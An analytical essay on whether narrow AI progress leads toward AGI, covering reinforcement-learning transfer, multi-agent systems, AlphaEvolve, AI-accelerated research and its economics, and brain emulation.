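A model that solves a problem only 1% of the time will almost certainly solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts, so testing with many attempts reveals abilities that the model has but seldom uses. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, training raised the Qwen model's single-attempt score from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts, however, the untrained model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. The gap is only two problems out of 30, but it fits the view that training made good answers more frequent without adding new ones. On the planning task BoxNet, by contrast, training raised the share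 solved in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so reinforcement learning can also expand the range of problems a model solves in practice, at least where it started out very weak.

Studies conflict on how useful mathematics is as a training subject. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum scores for models trained in one domain and tested in another. Nine of the twelve pairings improved on the untrained model, and mathematics was the most useful training subject. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared how training on each subject would change a model's internal weights. The changes from mathematics and coding often opposed those from other subjects, whereas the changes from questions about tables aligned with those from several others. These results may be compatible if a model with little practice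 in reasoning gains from mathematics, while one already trained heavily on mathematics gains little from more and may get worse at other subjects.

### General models against specialists

Transfer can also run from general to narrow, when a general-purpose model beats a system built for the job. The best-known case is from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

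A year later a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contestants' time limit, and the Olympiad's own markers graded it. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model, graded by former medallists the company had recruited.

This was a clear defeat for the specialists, but the winner had also benefited from narrow work. Google had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, some general advice on tackling Olympiad questions, and extra reinforcement learning on proofs. So we can't infer from the contest how well a model would do at mathematics if its developers had never singled the subject out.

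Competitive programming gives a closer comparison, because OpenAI built both systems. It made o1-ioi by training its reasoning model o1 further on programming and adding a hand-designed procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. For each part of a problem, the system wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold.

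OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general-purpose reasoning model, without the hand-designed procedure. It scored 396 within the normal limit of 50 submissions. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi. Although nobody had built in this method, o3 sometimes wrote a slow but simple program to check the output of a fast one.

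This supports Sutton's argument about general methods and computation, since more reinforcement learning replaced a procedure that people had designed by hand. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because OpenAI had also trained o3 on programming, and with more computation than its predecessor. The comparison therefore can't show how much of o3's skill came from code and how much came from everything else.

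General models are less able to replace specialized ones where the data look nothing like text. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run a machine-learning system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based forecasts since February 2025. AIFS learns from decades of weather records and predicts wind, temperature and pressure across a global grid. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. A language model can explain either subject very well, but it should use the specialized system to produce an actual forecast or structure.

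The 2026 experiments show a smaller version of this inside language models. Only the copy that Yang and colleagues trained on logic became good at logic, and in the multi-turn games of *Gym-V*, training on a game improved performance at it more than training on any other game did. General-purpose models seem to overtake specialists most easily in subjects that people write about at length and whose answers a computer can check. Chess is not really an exception, even though people have written so much about it, because the useful knowledge in a chess engine is in its search and evaluation, which are hard to learn from prose.

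### One factor behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which could be a sign that skill in one domain improves skill in another. This pattern also means that a single number can summarise many benchmark results reasonably well. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes such a number, called the Capabilities Index. GPT-4 from March 2023 scores about 126, Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 about 153, and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 about 162, with a margin of roughly three points either way.

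Factor analysis is a way of looking for such a common dimension. Suppose that each model $i$ has a single general ability $g_i$, and that its score on test $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly test $j$ depends on general ability, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of model $i$'s score that is specific to that model on that test. If we put everything on a common scale and the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

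That lets us work backwards from the correlations. If coding and mathematics correlate at 0.72, coding and science at 0.63, and mathematics and science at 0.56, then the square of coding's loading is $0.72 \times 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81$, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing coding's correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for science. A single factor will fit almost any three positive correlations, so checking whether one factor is enough requires at least a fourth test. If that test's loading is 0.6, it should correlate with coding, mathematics and science at 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, and if it doesn't, one factor is not enough.

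Epoch's researchers applied a closely related technique, principal component analysis, to benchmark scores. They found one large general dimension and a smaller one that separated models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models clustered at the long-task end.

None of this shows that training one skill raises another. Newer models have usually had more computation, more text and better engineering than older ones, and all three improve many skills at once. If three models score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 30, 50 and 70 on logic, the two skills are perfectly correlated. But if engineers then train the middle model on coding until it scores 80, its logic score could just as well stay at 50 as rise to the 70 predicted from the correlation. Finding out requires training one skill and then measuring the other. When Yang and colleagues did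 this, mathematics scores rose by 26 points and puzzle scores by only four.

### The uneven profile

A common factor also can't reveal weaknesses that the benchmarks don't test. The ten-domain test on which GPT-5 scored 57% does show some weaknesses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's score in each domain, out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
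|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In two years, the mathematics score rose from 4 to the maximum, while the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Three of the ten domains did not improve at all. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that excellence in one area improves the rest. Later models may have filled some of the gaps. A full mark in mathematics here means the level of a well-educated adult, so the scale leaves out anything the models have achieved above that.

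The total hides much of the unevenness between domains. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving every domain the same weight, because a high score for speed can then make up for having no long-term memory. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticizes the simple average and proposes a measure that accounts for how coherent the abilities are. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, the same as GPT-4. That seems too low for a model that had plainly improved, but an average of 57% is too high if most jobs need the missing ability.

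### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

The claim that narrow progress is sufficient for AGI has the least support. Even within one model, large gains in mathematics barely changed performance on puzzles and sometimes damaged the model's existing abilities. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. More training on a single subject would not obviously fix this and might make it worse.

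There is less evidence on whether training in any particular domain is necessary. Chat requests could replace mathematics problems, so no single narrow subject looks indispensable at this stage of training. But every model in these experiments had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and nobody has tried to build an equally capable model without them.

These results support the claim that narrow progress helps when it comes from training a general-purpose model on narrow tasks. They give much less support to the hope that improving separate narrow systems will have the same effect. All the transfer described here took place in general-purpose models, which had broad knowledge for the training to draw on. AlphaZero's chess network had no such knowledge, and improving a weather model won't teach it to write code.

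## Whether many narrow systems can add up to a general one

Separate narrow systems do not learn from one another, but they can work together. A collection with a narrow system for nearly every task, and a way to send each request to the right one, might count as AGI even though no single system in it did. Narrow progress could then be enough for AGI without any transfer between domains.

### Societies, services and patchworks

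In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, modelled human intelligence as the interaction of many simple parts, each of them mindless.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, applied a similar idea to the AI industry. AI developers make systems that perform tasks, such as translating a document, which Drexler calls services. Developing AI is itself a set of tasks, so AI can gradually take over that work too. Drexler expected this to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a collection that can supply a service for almost any task because some of its services develop new ones. In his slides for a workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" has the role that "general" has in AGI. He also thought that bounded services would be easier to control than one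 powerful agent, an argument close to the one for Tool AI.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how "patchwork AGI", a network of AI agents with complementary skills, could arise without anyone planning it. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that uses tools and acts over several steps. The best models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and shared standards such as the Agent2Agent protocol let those agents exchange work. People might not notice at first that AGI had arrived, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general.

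Drexler wanted to combine "relatively narrow" systems, such as a network that recognises faces and another that plays Go. Tomašev's agents, by contrast, only have to fall short of AGI, so a broad language model with some weak spots would qualify. Evidence that language models work well in teams is therefore not evidence that narrow systems would.

### How a collection would handle a request

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances. A coordinating agent receives the request and divides it among three others. One looks for market news and company filings, another extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and the third writes and runs code to find trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone.

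In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that many complex tasks don't split cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which changed as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share that changing impression.

A coordinator can also split a task that it should have left whole. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested language models on crafting tasks from Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished. A team divided the task among three agents, one for the recipe, one for the inventory and one for the crafting, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

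The coordinator must also choose a specialist for each part. Drexler suggests describing every task and service by a list of numbers, with similar things getting similar numbers, and sending each task to the closest service. This would be fast, since an algorithm he cites could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million candidates in milliseconds, but it might not be accurate. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that a language model got worse at choosing from a library of skills once the library passed a certain size. The decline came more from skills that were easy to confuse than from the number of skills. Drexler's method would probably have the same trouble, because it puts similar services close together. In that study, choosing a broad category first and then a skill within it reduced the problem.

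Then someone has to check the results and merge them. If the document reader mistakes thousands for millions, the analyst will find the wrong trend, and the report may still read well. Kim and colleagues used the text that agents produced as they worked to estimate how far mistakes spread. Compared with a single agent, errors grew about 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, and about fourfold when a coordinator checked them. But the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

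Drexler pictures services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks, with gaps where no specialist fits. When a task falls into a gap, another service would train a specialist for it, and the first user would have to wait and pay for the data and computing. If that failed, a broader and slower layer of automated AI research would look for a new design. But training a specialist requires examples, or at least a reliable way to grade its answers, and a truly unfamiliar task may have neither.

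### Errors over a long chain

Dividing work into many steps creates many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, and failures are independent, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

$$P = p^n$$

If a task takes 20 steps and a specialist system gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$), assuming that errors are independent and that any single error makes the task fail.

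Checking and retrying can repair much of this. Suppose that a checker catches a share $c$ of the wrong results, never rejects a right one, and orders one fresh attempt whenever it finds a mistake. Each step then succeeds with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c\,p$$

If the checker catches 80% of errors, each step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$, and the whole chain succeeds 79% of the time.

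Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting, which needs no separate checker. A language model answers the same step repeatedly until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If there is only one wrong answer in the running, the right one wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If each answer has a 95% chance of being right and voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in 7,000 steps and takes about 3.3 answers per step on average.

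| Arrangement | One step succeeds | All 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 95% | 36% |
| One retry, checker catches half of errors | 97.4% | 59% |
| One retry, checker catches 80% of errors | 98.8% | 79% |
| One retry, checker catches every error | 99.75% | 95% |
| Voting, lead of two | 99.72% | 95% |
| Voting, lead of three | 99.985% | 99.7% |

These figures assume that a second attempt is independent of the first. If one step in 50 is beyond the specialist, retrying cannot raise the chain's success rate above $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Voting also makes a bad specialist worse. One that is right 40% of the time would be right only 23% of the time after voting until one answer leads by three.

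Meyerson and colleagues tested their method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models of the time could reliably solve the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves. Meyerson's system used a separate call to a fairly small language model for each move, took votes, and threw out answers with warning signs such as a wrong format. It completed more than a million moves without an error.

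This is good evidence that a collection can be far more reliable than its members. But people had defined the steps beforehand, and Meyerson and colleagues treat how to split a task well automatically as a separate, open question. They also acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle.

### Teams of agents against single agents

Kim and colleagues let the models split the work themselves. They compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. They kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same. The table shows the average success rates, in per cent, of single agents and of teams under a central coordinator.

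| Task | Single agent | Team with coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| Minecraft crafting | 56.8 | 28.2 |

Across all four kinds of team and all six sets of tasks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%. The results ranged from +81% in financial analysis to −70% in Minecraft, where the worst teams had no communication between members. Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read filings while another reads the news, whereas each move in crafting depends on the one before. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do about 45% of the tasks, which suggests that teams add less as models improve. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so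 single agents have probably passed that mark on more tasks since then. However, the study limited teams by giving them the same budget as single agents, and a user who could spend more could let every member work at full length.

Weak models benefit least from working in teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models with 7 or 8 billion parameters consistently did worse in teams than alone. With models of about 70 billion parameters, performance peaked at a certain team size and then fell, sharply on reasoning tasks and more gently on knowledge questions. Meyerson's small models did so well probably because each had one tiny step to perform and didn't have to collaborate.

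A single agent may be able to provide some of the benefit of a team. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, one agent with a library of skills performed nearly as well as a group of agents and used fewer tokens and less time.

The agents in these experiments were all language models. None of the experiments tested whether narrow systems such as a chess engine, a face recogniser and a weather model could be combined into a general one, so the results bear more on Tomašev's patchwork than on Drexler's original idea.

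### Whether the coordinator has to be general

A general-purpose model divided the work in Kim's teams, and people divided it in Meyerson's puzzle. This weakens the case that narrow systems can add up to a general one. Ngo argued that combining modules to perform new tasks requires a broad understanding of the world. If he is right, the coordinator is already general, and the specialists only make it better at particular jobs.

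Ngo guessed that Drexler would reply by breaking up the coordinator too. One narrow service could divide legal requests, another could divide engineering requests, and a simple sorter could tell the two apart. This works for familiar requests, but when an unfamiliar one arrives, something has to recognise that no category fits and work out what to do. Drexler gives this job to the services that develop new services, and in his slides he equates automated service development with general intelligence. So he can accept the objection and keep his picture of what general AI might look like. But the generality then comes from the ability to develop new services, not from having many existing ones.

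Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a patchwork might not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from each other in a market. Human economies achieve things that nobody could organise alone. But their buyers and sellers are people, who can work out what they need and tell whether they got it, whereas a chess engine has no way to work out what to buy.

Drexler's best counterexample is a 2017 translation system in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts came to specialise in different aspects of language during training, without anyone assigning them roles. The managing component was no more general than the system as a whole. But all the parts were trained together on a single task, and the result was a better translator, so the example shows that narrow parts can make a stronger narrow system.

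A coordinator may still not need to be very good. The generalist in the earlier toy case scores 0.4 on each of ten tasks. If it had perfect specialists for three of them, called the right one nine times out of ten, and scored zero when it did not, its average would rise from 0.4 to 0.55, with no change on the other seven tasks. Narrow systems could in this way raise an uneven general model past the threshold for AGI, provided that they cover its weak spots.

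Ngo also expected economic pressure to favour general systems. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so if many services need the same abilities, it may be cheaper to build those abilities once, in a single system. Language models have developed much as he expected. Four years after his report, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas one general technology now translates, summarises and writes code. He added that developers still adapt these models to particular roles.

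### Parts that are made for each other

Ben Goertzel thinks a collection of AI components can fail to produce general intelligence even if it has all the right parts. In an essay for IIIM, an AI research institute in Iceland, he argues that separate groups of researchers built these components from different theories and tuned them for different tasks, whereas the parts of the brain evolved together, like the organs of the body. He suspects that AI mainly lacks "cognitive synergy", a close fit between components that lets them support one another while they work.

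Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, says two processes have synergy if each can help the other when it gets stuck. He expects a general intelligence to need different ways of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and past experiences. Each tends to run into more possibilities than it can examine, and needs the others to narrow them down. AlphaGo Zero's search and neural network help each other in this way on a small scale. The agents in the financial example don't, since the analyst just waits for a figure if the document reader gets stuck on an odd table.

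Goertzel calls the idea a conjecture. He built it into the design of OpenCog, his own AGI project, but his 2017 paper gives a mathematical definition and no experiment. Kim's results only partly support him. Teams nearly doubled the success rate in financial analysis by exchanging ordinary text, without being specially designed to fit together, so a shared language can evidently replace some of the close fit that Goertzel wants. But Kim and colleagues attribute the teams' failures on other tasks partly to the information lost when agents compress what they know into messages. A direct test would train the same specialists together and separately, then compare the two groups on tasks new to both.

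## How AI that is good at coding and research speeds up AI development

A narrow AI system can help people build AGI sooner, even if it never becomes part of the AGI. For example, software that only lays out computer chips can improve those chips, which lets a laboratory train a larger general model for the same money. A system that can only write programs or only run experiments can also speed up the laboratory's work.

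Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in computing hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product is about 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". Most of the progress in algorithms has come from many small improvements, and few breakthroughs have matched the transformer, the design behind today's language models. AI is already quite good at finding small improvements when a computer can measure them.

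### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve then picks a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with some earlier programs and their scores. A language model replies with an edit, giving the lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve makes the edit, runs the new program and scores it. To save time, it can start with easy tests and give the harder ones only to candidates that pass. Promising programs go into the database, where they can become starting points for later edits. The database keeps a variety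 of programs as well as the best ones, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that becomes useful later. When Novikov and colleagues switched off this evolution by giving the model the same initial program every time, the results were clearly worse.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method needs 64, and a 1969 method by the mathematician Volker Strassen needs 49. AlphaEvolve's result was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also extend to larger grids.

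Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems.

| Task | What AlphaEvolve found | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | A short rule for ranking the machines | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle |
| Multiplying matrices when training Gemini | A better way to divide the work into blocks | This step runs 23% faster, and training takes 1% less time |
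| Running a large transformer model | Edits to code that another program had already optimised | The main attention routine runs 32% faster |
| Designing a circuit for Google's AI chips | Some unnecessary bits to remove | Conventional design tools later found the same improvement |

These are the company's own figures, but Google confirmed the first by measuring it after the new rule went into use. The work on matrix multiplication also saved engineers' time. Novikov and colleagues say that days of automated experiments replaced several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the engineering time as weeks.

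AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a computer can score the answer. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, and it would be hard to write an evaluation function that scores how promising a new direction for AI research is.

### Amdahl's law

Making one step 23% faster shortened Gemini's training by only 1% because that step is a small part of the whole. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the exact relationship:

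$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}$$

- $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, from 0 to 1;
- $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes;
- the speed-up is how many times faster the whole job becomes.

If 80% of the work runs 10 times faster, the whole runs $1/(0.2 + 0.08)$, or about 3.6, times faster. However fast that 80% becomes, the whole can never run more than 5 times faster, because the other 20% still takes as long as before. Google's figures imply that the matrix step took about 5% of Gemini's training time. Even if AlphaEvolve had made that step instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

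The table shows the speed-up of the whole job for different values of $p$ and $s$.

| Share of the work that gets faster | That part 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Human input can limit the speed of research in the same way. Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) gives an example in which people's share of the work falls from 50% to 1%. If the machines' share takes no time, the work goes from twice as fast as people could do it alone to 100 times as fast, which is a 50-fold speedup. A gain of "ninety-nine times" is correct only as the increase over a baseline in which people do everything. If the machines are only 10 times faster than people, the same fall from 50% to 1% makes the work about five times as fast.

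Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe how narrow AI strengthens the economic incentive to build AGI. As narrow AI takes over the tasks it can do, the remaining tasks, which require adaptability, make up a growing part of the economy. Narrow AI could therefore hasten AGI by making it more valuable, even if it gives AGI developers no technical help.

### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is the share of lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

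The share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If engineers used to spend a fifth of their time writing code, a machine that wrote all of it instantly would make them only 1.25 times as productive, because they would still have to decide what to build and check the result. Anthropic's staff already can't review code as fast as Claude produces it, so the company now has Claude review every proposed change as well.

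Other measurements measure productivity more directly. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

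Claude has improved most at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But the result depends heavily on how inefficient the code was at the start, so these speedups are not a reason to expect a similar gain in training a frontier model.

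Research judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the researchers had done badly. On another 127, where the researchers had made a strong choice, the second Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

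Anthropic also let a group of Claude agents run a research project, published in April 2026, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models at production scale.

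OpenAI's researchers have taken up such agents quickly. An OpenAI chart, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows that its median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August. The chart does not measure how much more research they get done.

### When gains feed on themselves

A faster research process can produce better AI, which can speed up research again. This leads to ever faster progress only if, with each round of improvement, research speeds up by more than it gets harder. Suppose the first round takes a year and doubles the speed of research. If the next round needs 1.5 times as much work, it will take nine months, and progress will accelerate. If it needs twice as much, it will take another year. If it needs three times as much, it will take 18 months, and progress will slow down even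 though AI is helping.

People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what the term covers. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, note that some use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth. In a paper with seven other economists, they avoid the term and examine when acceleration would sustain itself without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

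Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give this condition:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

- $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train a model to a given level;
- $R$ is research effort, which combines researchers, AI systems doing research, and computing power for experiments;
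- $C$ is AI capability, which they measure with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index;
- $g_A$ and $g_R$ are the yearly growth rates of efficiency and effort;
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index;
- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of efficiency on capability. Their estimate is 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

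They assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first term is 1. This means laboratories have had to double their research effort each time efficiency doubled to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. For the process to sustain itself, better AI would have to supply that extra effort. A gain of 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

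The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported, their productivity has risen about 9% per point. At 15% per point, they would be nearly 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

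The true figure could well be below 9%. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and human labour is just one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. The calculation shows what to measure, but it is too uncertain to establish whether acceleration has begun. METR's researchers call it very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

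Even fully automated AI research could slow down if good ideas became harder to find or computing power ran short. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to one. AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running the experiment may still take weeks on thousands of chips. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments.

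Acceleration could also begin and then stop. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, the total cost can fall by at most half. Similarly, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts" that end unless AI starts to improve the remaining bottlenecks. Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to turn any explosive growth into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when those limits will take effect.

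### Narrow acceleration and general systems

Even self-sustaining acceleration might not lead to AGI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow ones are enough to sustain the acceleration. AI could keep getting better at code optimisation and other work that computers can easily check, such as mathematics, while making little progress on messier tasks. Broad abilities might depend on data that better algorithms can't supply.

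Narrow progress might also lead to general abilities. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that is only trying to raise benchmark scores but discovers an algorithm that lets AI learn from far fewer examples, or keep learning while people use it. Such a discovery could matter a lot, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. It would support a strong form of the stepping-stone claim, in which a system invents a general ability that it lacked, but so far this is only a possibility.

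The systems that speed up AI research today are not very narrow. Claude is a general-purpose model, and AlphaEvolve uses two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro to produce fewer but better ones. The person who sets the task makes the work narrow by choosing the goal and the scoring rule.

DeepMind's earlier systems suggest that this generality helps. AlphaTensor, which specialised in matrix multiplication, improved on the known methods for 4×4 matrices only in binary arithmetic. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's immediate predecessor, used small language models trained only on code and gained nothing from larger ones. It could improve a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve also did worse when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to one small model. DeepMind changed other things between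 FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, so we can't credit the whole improvement to more general models. But the improvement fits the pattern of general systems overtaking specialists at tasks that a computer can score.

Narrow programs still contribute to this process. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a few lines long and can only rank machines, yet it frees computing power across Google's data centres. The chip-design tools that found the same simplification as AlphaEvolve are narrow too. But in the scheduling case, a general-purpose model came first and wrote the narrow program, which is the reverse of the order in the stepping-stone claim.

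## Routes to AGI that do not pass through narrow AI

One workable route that avoids narrow AI would refute the claim that AGI requires it. Researchers have tried copying a brain, searching automatically for a learning algorithm, and designing a general system from scratch. None has produced AGI, and all three have drawn on narrow AI.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would recreate a brain in software. Human brains have general intelligence, so a faithful copy of one would count as AGI even if nobody understood how it worked. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary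 leaves out, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either recall the memory or report that it was missing.

Researchers first record the activity of a living brain. Then they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This gives them a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Finally, they add rules for how the neurons behave and run the result on a computer. The table shows how far mapping and recording had progressed by late 2025.

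| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | All 302 neurons, in about ten individuals | About half of the neurons |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain, in one female and one male | Tens of thousands of neurons |
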